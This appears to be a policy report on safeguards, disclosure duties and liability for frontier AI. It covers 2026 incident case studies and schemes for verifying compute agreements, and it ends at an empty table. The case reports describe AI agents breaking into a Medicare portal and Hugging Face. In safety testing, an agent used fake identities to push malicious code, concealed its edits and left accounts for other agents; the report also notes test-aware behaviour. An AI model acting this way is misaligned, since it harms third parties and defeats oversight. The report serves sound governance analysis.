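# Verifiable safeguards, disclosure duties and liability for frontier AI: designs, evidence and cross-border effects

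## The three instruments and the problem of harm across borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these are the models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 summary of a white paper, gives an early definition that covers highly capable models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety and global security.

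Danger of that sort is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers have used the amount of computing in training as a proxy. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's frontier AI statute in a database of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a Cold War example of how proxies can fail. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile system that entered an orbital path but left it before completing a circuit, which complied with the treaty's wording but defeated its purpose. Similarly, a model that reached dangerous abilities with less computing would escape a frontier AI law that relied on this threshold.

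As of December 2026, the common description of frontier AI as "unregulated" is accurate only for some countries and some stages of development. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally. The US federal government relies on developers' consent. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 disclaims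 any authority to license AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and the commitment that the White House and leading companies released in October is also voluntary, as Londono (2026) explains in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The UK has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no frontier AI statute. "Unregulated" is therefore accurate in a fairly narrow sense, which is that no national law in the US or the UK obliges a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, or to let the government test it. General law, including negligence law, still applies in both countries.

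The gap is wider still for most of the world, because the developers are in other countries. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. This leaves people and systems in one country exposed to harm from AI developed, run or released in another, an exposure called cross-border vulnerability.

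### Safeguards, disclosure and liability

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to stop a model from causing or enabling harm, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon or sealing off the computers on which a company tests a new model. A safeguard is verifiable if someone outside the company can get evidence about it without taking the company's word. The evidence can come from an audit, in which an independent body with access to non-public information examines a developer's safety claims, or from attestation, in which hardware or software produces signed evidence that a stated program ran on stated inputs. A signed record can show that a filter was running on a given day, but someone has to attack the filter to find out whether a determined user could get round it.

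A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority. Some information is made public, such as a summary of the tests a company ran before release, and some goes to a government in confidence. An incident report notifies an authority, within a set time, that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm. Without checking, readers have to rely on the company's honesty, so designers of these rules usually pair disclosure with verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the pairing behind California's law: companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims.

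Civil liability makes a company pay for harm. Its two basic forms are negligence and strict liability. Suppose an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers rather than only producing text) gets out of a developer's test environment and destroys the records of a hospital abroad, at a cost of $10 million. Under negligence, the hospital recovers its money only if it proves that the developer took less than reasonable care, for instance by leaving the test machines connected to the internet unnecessarily. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the hospital bears the loss. Under strict liability, the hospital has to prove only that the agent caused the damage, and the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

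The choice between negligence and strict liability determines how much a victim needs to know. A negligence claim depends on what the developer did, and the developer holds those records. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of firms involved in building them systematically disadvantage claimants, and describes a gradual movement in legal debate towards strict liability for high-risk systems. A rebuttable presumption is a middle option, in which the court assumes that the system was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Even under strict liability, the hospital must trace the agent to its developer and then find a court that can make the developer pay.

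Lawyers call rules that act before harm *ex ante* and rules that act after it *ex post*. Audits and required safeguards are *ex ante* and damages are *ex post*, although the prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to spend on precautions. Incident reporting does both, because an accident triggers the report and the report is meant to prevent the next accident. Tran finds that research on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention and given much less attention to who compensates whom afterwards.

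An *ex ante* rule requires the regulator to know which precautions matter. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI lists avoiding this requirement as an advantage of liability. Liability increases automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap and effective ones. The drawback is that damages come only after the harm, and they are a poor remedy for mass deaths or for a loss larger than everything the company owns. The commentary also observes that developers, users and intermediaries can divide liability among themselves by contract, but that contracts cannot do this efficiently for third parties, who have not agreed to them. The hospital in the example is such a third party, as are many of the people whom foreign AI could hurt.

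### Four channels

Tran defines cross-border AI harms as those whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state. The definition covers both catastrophes that no single state could handle and small cases, such as that of the Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Harm can cross borders through at least four channels.

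Software is the most direct way for harm to cross borders. Hospitals, banks and ministries around the world run the same operating systems and code libraries, so whoever finds a flaw in one can attack users everywhere. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Claude Mythos Preview is among the models that have found and exploited severe flaws at scale. UN Today reports that Anthropic held it back from the public and gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. No government had required Anthropic to do this. Institutions outside that group presumably had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software they use.

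Agents can also act directly on systems in other countries. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers in many countries share AI models. Hugging Face is based in the US, so the case is better evidence of how agents could cause such harm than of damage to another country. However, such an intrusion does not depend on where the target is.

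The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, alter and run a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee singles out Chinese developers, whose models are increasingly open-weight, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on Llama, a model family from the US company Meta. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court has jurisdiction over the company that deployed it, but Meta's responsibility is unsettled.

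The remaining channel is competition, since a developer or a state may relax safety measures to keep pace with a rival and expose people in third countries to the added risk. On 21 May 2026 President Trump pulled back from signing a draft order on frontier AI over concern that it would hurt US competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order he signed twelve days later asks developers to submit certain models for voluntary review 30 days before release. The Next Web reported that the draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but Crowell & Moring describe the draft and the signed order as similar. Rivalry does not always lower standards. Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points to a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab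 that requires tests for extreme risks before release.

The instruments do not fit these channels equally well. An intrusion by an AI agent has a victim and may have a traceable culprit, so it suits both incident reports and lawsuits. Checks on open-weight models are most useful before publication, because the models cannot be withdrawn afterwards. A race between developers injures nobody in particular until something goes wrong, so until then there is no one to bring a claim. The race might slow if each side had evidence that the other was not cutting corners. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reaches a partly similar view. It scores nine policy areas on four reasons for states to cooperate, including harm that crosses borders and the chance for companies to move to the laxest jurisdiction. It rates the benefits of cooperation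 as strong for model evaluations and incident monitoring, but does not include liability among the nine areas.

### The argument for using all three

The case for combining the instruments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule binds a developer only if someone can see when the developer breaks it.
2. People outside the company can see a breach only if information leaves the company and they can check it.
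3. A developer takes care for people abroad only if harm to them costs it something.
4. A country that wants protection from foreign AI therefore needs disclosure to get the information out, verification to check it, and liability to put a price on harm abroad.

Each "only if" is too strong. Companies sometimes follow rules that nobody enforces. For example, the California legislature found that the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently enough. Whistleblowers or a victim's computer logs can reveal breaches without any disclosure duty. And Anthropic gave up revenue when it restricted Mythos Preview without being forced to by a law or lawsuit, although concern for its reputation may have been part of the reason. The premises are more plausible as claims about what a government can rely on. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Brando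 Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A government in that position relies on what the company chose to publish. A government also needs staff to use its power to check, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

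There is a larger gap between the third premise and the conclusion. The premise calls for a cost, and liability is only one kind. A fine or an order to withdraw a model from a large market would also work, and the EU can impose both on foreign companies that sell there. A country with a small market may need liability more, because threatening to exclude a developer would have little effect, but its courts may also find it harder to collect damages.

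The conclusion has two versions, which need different evidence. The strong claim is that no governance of frontier AI works without all three instruments. One regime that worked with two of them would refute it, and there are serious proposals for such regimes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one in which the state gives companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, and another that replaces liability with a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. California started with disclosure, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press criticised the state's expert report on frontier AI for stopping short of liability. Some opponents of regulation would instead keep only liability. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, attributes this position to the investor Joe Lonsdale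 and replies that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. This reply is part of the strong claim, and Marcus offers little evidence for it beyond the difficulty of applying current law to AI.

The weak claim is that each instrument makes governance work better than it would without it. This is easier to believe, but it could still be false, because the instruments can interfere with one another. A company that publishes a frank account of a near-accident may give a future plaintiff evidence against it. The immunity proposal is based on this worry, and would protect companies from lawsuits so that they can be open. According to the Institute for Law & AI's commentary, disclosure and liability are likely to help each other, since parties who know the risks can allocate them sensibly by contract. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on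 whether the law protects incident reports from use in court.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the premises about visibility. Case reports record how outsiders learned of a breach, but they cannot give a rate because they omit unreported breaches. Researchers can also compare what legal texts require developers to disclose with what company documents show they disclose. Controlled tests, in which researchers attack a safeguard or plant a flaw for a checker to find, give rates, but only for the set-up tested. Field experiments can test whether an auditor's pay and independence affect the findings, though most have been in other industries. Work on whether one state could check another's developers at all is so far largely theoretical.

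Evidence on the premise about cost comes from economic models of when the threat of damages makes a company careful, and from court claims, which test whether victims can win those damages. Nuclear, oil and space accidents add a record of who paid foreign victims and how much, though such accidents are generally easier to trace than those involving software. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) adds expert opinion from a survey of specialists on 27 measures. Three stood out, with more than 60 per cent of the experts agreeing that they were effective in each of four areas of risk: incident reports together with the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The experts were judging measures that hardly any government had yet made compulsory for frontier models.

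## Case reports: AI incidents of 2026 that crossed borders

Three incidents from 2026 left enough of a public record to follow step by step. In the first, a US company's model found flaws in software used worldwide, and the company chose which organisations could use the model. In the second, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. In the third, agents being tested in Britain acted against real software developers. Nobody has shown serious damage in any of them. The record gives dates, so readers can ask at which point a verified safeguard, a disclosure duty or the prospect of paying damages would have made a difference.

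### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system often used in firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

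Maintainers had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of its description, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description existed in April.

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which started with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Lowenkron and Anderson reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

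Most governments and banks had no access to Mythos. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued two weeks later that all relevant institutions should have it (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access. According to The Next Web (2026), they wanted it because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use daily, and no European institution could see the findings. Even US agencies were still negotiating terms in mid-April (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026).

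At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to open the model to roughly 70 more organisations. White House officials privately told the company that they disagreed. Lowenkron and Anderson relay the explanation in the Wall Street Journal that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On 2 June, after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. The objection may have delayed that expansion by a month, but the public record does not show whether it did.

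On 12 June the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version with stronger safeguards that the company sold to the public. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Accounts of the motive differ. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who pointed to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The government restored access for selected US companies and agencies on 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*,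 2026).

Europe waited longer for access. Anthropic had offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in early June, days before the directive. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that ENISA did not yet have effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). British banks still had no access in mid-July, Seers reported for Reuters in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, but by then there was a newer version it could not use, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

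Existing law barely covered any of this. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, notes that California's statute requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks but does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model, and that it caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, requires a full risk assessment two weeks before a model goes on the European market. Mythos Preview had not gone on that market, so CMS doubted whether the EU had any authority over it. Keeping the model off the European market protected Europeans from its misuse but also kept it away from their regulators. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. ENISA got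 access after those powers began, but also after the US directive ended, and either could explain the timing.

A disclosure duty would have made the most difference to the institutions left out. It could have required Anthropic to tell foreign authorities which widely used products had serious unfixed flaws. The disclosure would have had to be confidential, because publishing the details would have helped attackers. Verification mattered less for the decision to withhold the model, which Anthropic had already made, although outside tests helped establish that the danger was real. CMS reports that Mythos completed an average of 22 of 32 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, against 16 for the next best model. Liability would have had little direct effect, since no outsider had an identified loss to claim for.

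### Restraint and patching

Opponents of new rules can also cite the Mythos episode. Anthropic held the model back without a legal order, defenders got a head start, and no catastrophe followed. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found that by mid-year 126 of the Glasswing findings had appeared in the public catalogue of software flaws and attackers had demonstrably used one. Some partners moved fast. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May. The research group Epoch AI (2026) calculated that notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos.

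The claim about patching is the weaker part of this argument. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. The company expected more fixes to follow, since most reports were recent, but it also said some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the figures, objecting that Anthropic would not release the details and was asking outsiders to trust it.

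Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, used Anthropic's public ledger for a partial check about five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Most of the rest were not yet in the ledger. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's records. The ledger must leave out many fixes that partners made to their own products, since Mozilla's total for Firefox alone is larger than 202.

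If so many of the reported flaws were still open after five months, patching is probably not the main reason attackers had used so few. More likely, attackers did not know about them. That protection lasts only while Anthropic keeps the details secret and no careless developer has an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

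The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) builds its reply, *After Mythos*, on this point. It calls Anthropic's decision responsible but voluntary, and argues that little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same. It cites an allegation that OpenAI deployed a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that had reached the company's own "high" risk level for cybersecurity, without safeguards that some critics thought this level required. ARI wants independent checks before deployment, based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

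Later events have weakened the reply somewhat. Chatham House reports that OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request, and the June directive showed that the government could take a model off the market within days. So the next developer did hold back, under some pressure. But the government had set no public standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. The directive also restricted access by nationality, cutting off allied governments that, as Just Security points out, were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Other countries cannot plan around that kind of control. A legal requirement to show an outside body that a model's safeguards work would have made little difference to Mythos Preview, but it could matter a great deal for a company less inclined to delay a release.

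### The Medicare data portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the safeguards typical of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

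OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the Australian government also had no evidence of this when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, though its investigation was continuing. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised. The known harm is small, and most of the criticism was about the delays.

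| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | Nobody notices the breach until OpenAI reviews old agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI has recorded the breach but has not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travels from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The government knows at the top but has not told the public |

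OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre received a report the same day. Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

It is unclear which law OpenAI might have broken. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government now plans one for 2027. Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. California's law, which also covers internal models, requires reports of critical safety incidents, but CMS's example of such an incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is far more serious than viewing a statistics website's program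 files.

A legal duty to notify the victim within a set time of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the incident and Australia did not. If the law had also named an office to receive these notices, several of the next nine days might have been saved. The duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, whom Coker quotes, thought the slow detection was the main lesson and recommended monitoring what agents do as they run.

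An outside auditor could verify such monitoring by having an agent attempt a harmless intrusion against a dummy website and checking whether the alarm goes off and the agent stops. Of the measures considered here, a working monitor had the best chance of preventing the breach. Damages would probably have been too small to matter much to OpenAI, since the visible losses are the agency's costs of investigation and repair. Liability would have influenced the company mainly through fear of a worse case, such as the theft of patient records, and only if an Australian victim could sue.

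### The AI Security Institute's test

The third incident began during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that checks AI models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

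Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious sequence, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one run.

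By subtraction, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained such an action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These figures are a poor guide to how the models compare in general because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the later agents that reused its accounts were not independent of it. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route, although AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

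The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account about a week later, worked with GitHub to inform the users the agent had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties. The UK had no frontier AI statute, so only general rules applied, such as GitHub's terms of service, which GitHub confirmed the agent had violated.

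AISI said that its own choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, but that it had not expected conduct this severe. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, more bluntly described the institute as having accidentally attacked other organisations. Anthropic's first statement, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. The company was harsher in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), where it called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

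At first AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over fully to real work.

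It is not entirely clear how far the missing filters explain the incident. AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that invited users get Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5. Their set-up may therefore be closer to the tested one than the general public's is.

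Checking Anthropic's safeguards more thoroughly would not have prevented this incident, because the tester had turned them off to do the checking. It would have helped if AISI had restricted the agents' network access and monitored each run live, and the institute has since said it will do both. Requiring outside testing would mean more testers running capable models without filters, and so more places from which an agent could reach the internet. Such a requirement would therefore need containment rules for the testers as well.

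Earlier disclosure did not prevent it either. OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. That left little time to redesign a test, and the agent in that intrusion had escaped from a closed environment, whereas AISI had opened its test environment to the internet. Still, the runs went ahead despite a public warning about agents attacking real systems. If the malicious code had caused damage, a court would have had to divide responsibility between the company that trained the model and the government body that removed its filters.

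### Limits of the case evidence

The three cases are not a random sample. All involve models from two American companies, and the public knows of them because Anthropic announced its model, OpenAI wrote to its victim and AISI published its own mistake. The further agent incidents that OpenAI has published are also selective, since the company decides what to include. A developer that never searched its logs would have no incidents to report and would look safer than one that did. The absence of a comparable Chinese case is therefore very weak evidence about the safety of Chinese models.

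Searches of old records can partly correct for this. Anthropic had four incidents in its cybersecurity tests in which a configuration error connected Claude to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a closed simulation. Anthropic then scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own transcripts, according to iTnews. Both organisations searched their own files, and Anthropic relied on its own model to review them. AISI says it plans to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review its incident.

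The cases also cannot show what would have happened under other rules. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, attackers might have caused great damage, or defenders with the same tool might have kept pace with them. In the Medicare case, Canberra could have received notice weeks earlier under a reporting deadline that started on discovery. But such a deadline could also have made OpenAI less willing to review billions of old runs, which is how the company found the breach.

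## Theory of verification: how one state could check another's AI developers

In each of the 2026 incidents, outsiders learned what had happened from the organisation running the model. Verification would let a foreign government find out for itself. Researchers have described in some detail how one state could check another's AI developers, usually with rivals such as the United States and China in mind. Almost all of this work analyses designs on paper, so it can show that checking is feasible if certain devices work and certain people cooperate, but not that those conditions will be met.

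### What makes a rule checkable

An outsider can check whether a party is following a rule only if the rule is precise and there is evidence that would look different if the party were breaking it. The outsider must be able to get that evidence without exposing secrets that the inspected party would refuse to give up. For an AI developer, these include the model's parameters, training data and code.

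A limit on training computation meets these conditions fairly well. Suppose two states agree that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The total depends on how many chips a developer runs, how fast and for how long. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach the limit. A developer that broke the rule would have to hide a building full of chips or pretend that the chips were doing something else. An inspector could, at least in principle, add up the hours each chip ran without reading the model's parameters.

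A rule that a model must not help an attacker is hard to verify. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as help, since much of what an attacker wants to know is also in textbooks. The rule covers every request that anyone might make, but a test covers only a sample. One failure would therefore disprove compliance, but even thousands of passes would not prove it. The inspector must also confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that engineers could eventually solve this last problem. They are less hopeful about the tests themselves, because the science of evaluating models is still young.

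The computing limit is easier to check, but it is only a proxy for danger, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

### Four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, confine themselves to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. In their scheme, each state confidentially declares its large collections of AI chips and what it uses them for. A state that wants to cheat then has four options:

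1. Give a false account of what it did on declared chips.
2. Give a true account of something that breaks the rule, and hope that the inspector misses the breach.
3. Run extra, undeclared work on declared chips.
4. Use chips that it never declared.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the option least likely to be detected, so the scheme is only about as good as its weakest part. Excellent sensors in every declared data centre would not detect an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues identify six approaches that could each cover all four options if states built them in full. One relies on the AI chips themselves, two on separate devices and three on people.

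### Security features inside the chips

Some AI chips already have a feature called secure boot, which stops them from running unapproved system software. Approved software could make a chip keep a signed record of the code and data that produced each model, which would expose false accounts and undeclared work on known chips. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted information into a program they have both examined, so an inspector could test a model without seeing its parameters. To deal with hidden chips, manufacturers could design chips to stop working unless an inspector regularly renewed a licence. A serious objection is that this would also let the inspector switch off another country's computers.

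A state could defeat this approach by extracting the secret key a chip uses to sign its records, or by arranging for a flaw in the chip's design or manufacture. Nvidia, Huawei and other companies have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break the protection of an Intel security module in 2020. Many such flaws are in the hardware and can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

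### Devices attached to the chips

Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to chips already in use. One type, the network tap, copies a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced, which could reveal a false account or a large undeclared job. The inspected state could evade this check by encrypting the traffic and withholding the key, or by arranging the work so that little data crosses the monitored links. A tap that captured all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chip. Nobody has fully worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. Funding for this research has been modest. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled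 guarantees, and in 2025 announced a further $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more generally.

The other type of device is a sensor that measures power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would also rerun random segments of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get roughly the same result. If the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or the work seems to take too long, the state may be running something else. A careful cheat would keep undeclared work within the margin of error, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error leaves room for 5,000 chips of such work. A state might also craft data and code so that the rerun segments match a training run that never took place, and the methods for catching crafted data are unfinished. The sensors could be fairly simple, but accurate accounting might need one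 for each of millions of chips.

Taps and sensors cannot find a data centre where nobody has installed them, so each would need to be combined with another measure, such as tracking chips from the factory onward or locking the chips inside tamper-proof servers.

### People

The other three approaches depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read parts of their employer's declaration and regularly meet inspectors in person. Those who reported a lie would have legal protection and perhaps receive a reward. Whistleblowers could reveal any of the four kinds of cheating. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes close to ready, but cannot say how well they would work. A state could try to prevent leaks by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, not counting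 Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254, but a secret project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions, as they do in other fields. This can work even if employees do not want to reveal anything, but they can rehearse a false story. Reliable lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

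Finally, states can use their intelligence agencies, which already recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the other side's consent. The inspected state can respond with counter-intelligence. Countries without strong agencies would have to rely on the findings of those that have them, and may find it hard to confirm an accusation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often been in this position, because it has learned of many nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

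### How much detection is enough?

Inspections can deter a state without catching every breach. Suppose that a breach gains a state 1 unit, and that a state that is caught forfeits this gain and loses a further 3 units. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average result of cheating is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 3, or 1 − 4*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 25 per cent. With a gain of 9 units and the same penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75 per cent. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from AI might therefore cheat even if inspections were quite good.

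Suppose six checks each catch 10 per cent of breaches and wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest states. Their combined accuracy depends heavily on how the checks relate to one another.

| Arrangement of the six checks | Breaches caught | Honest states accused | Enough to deter at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
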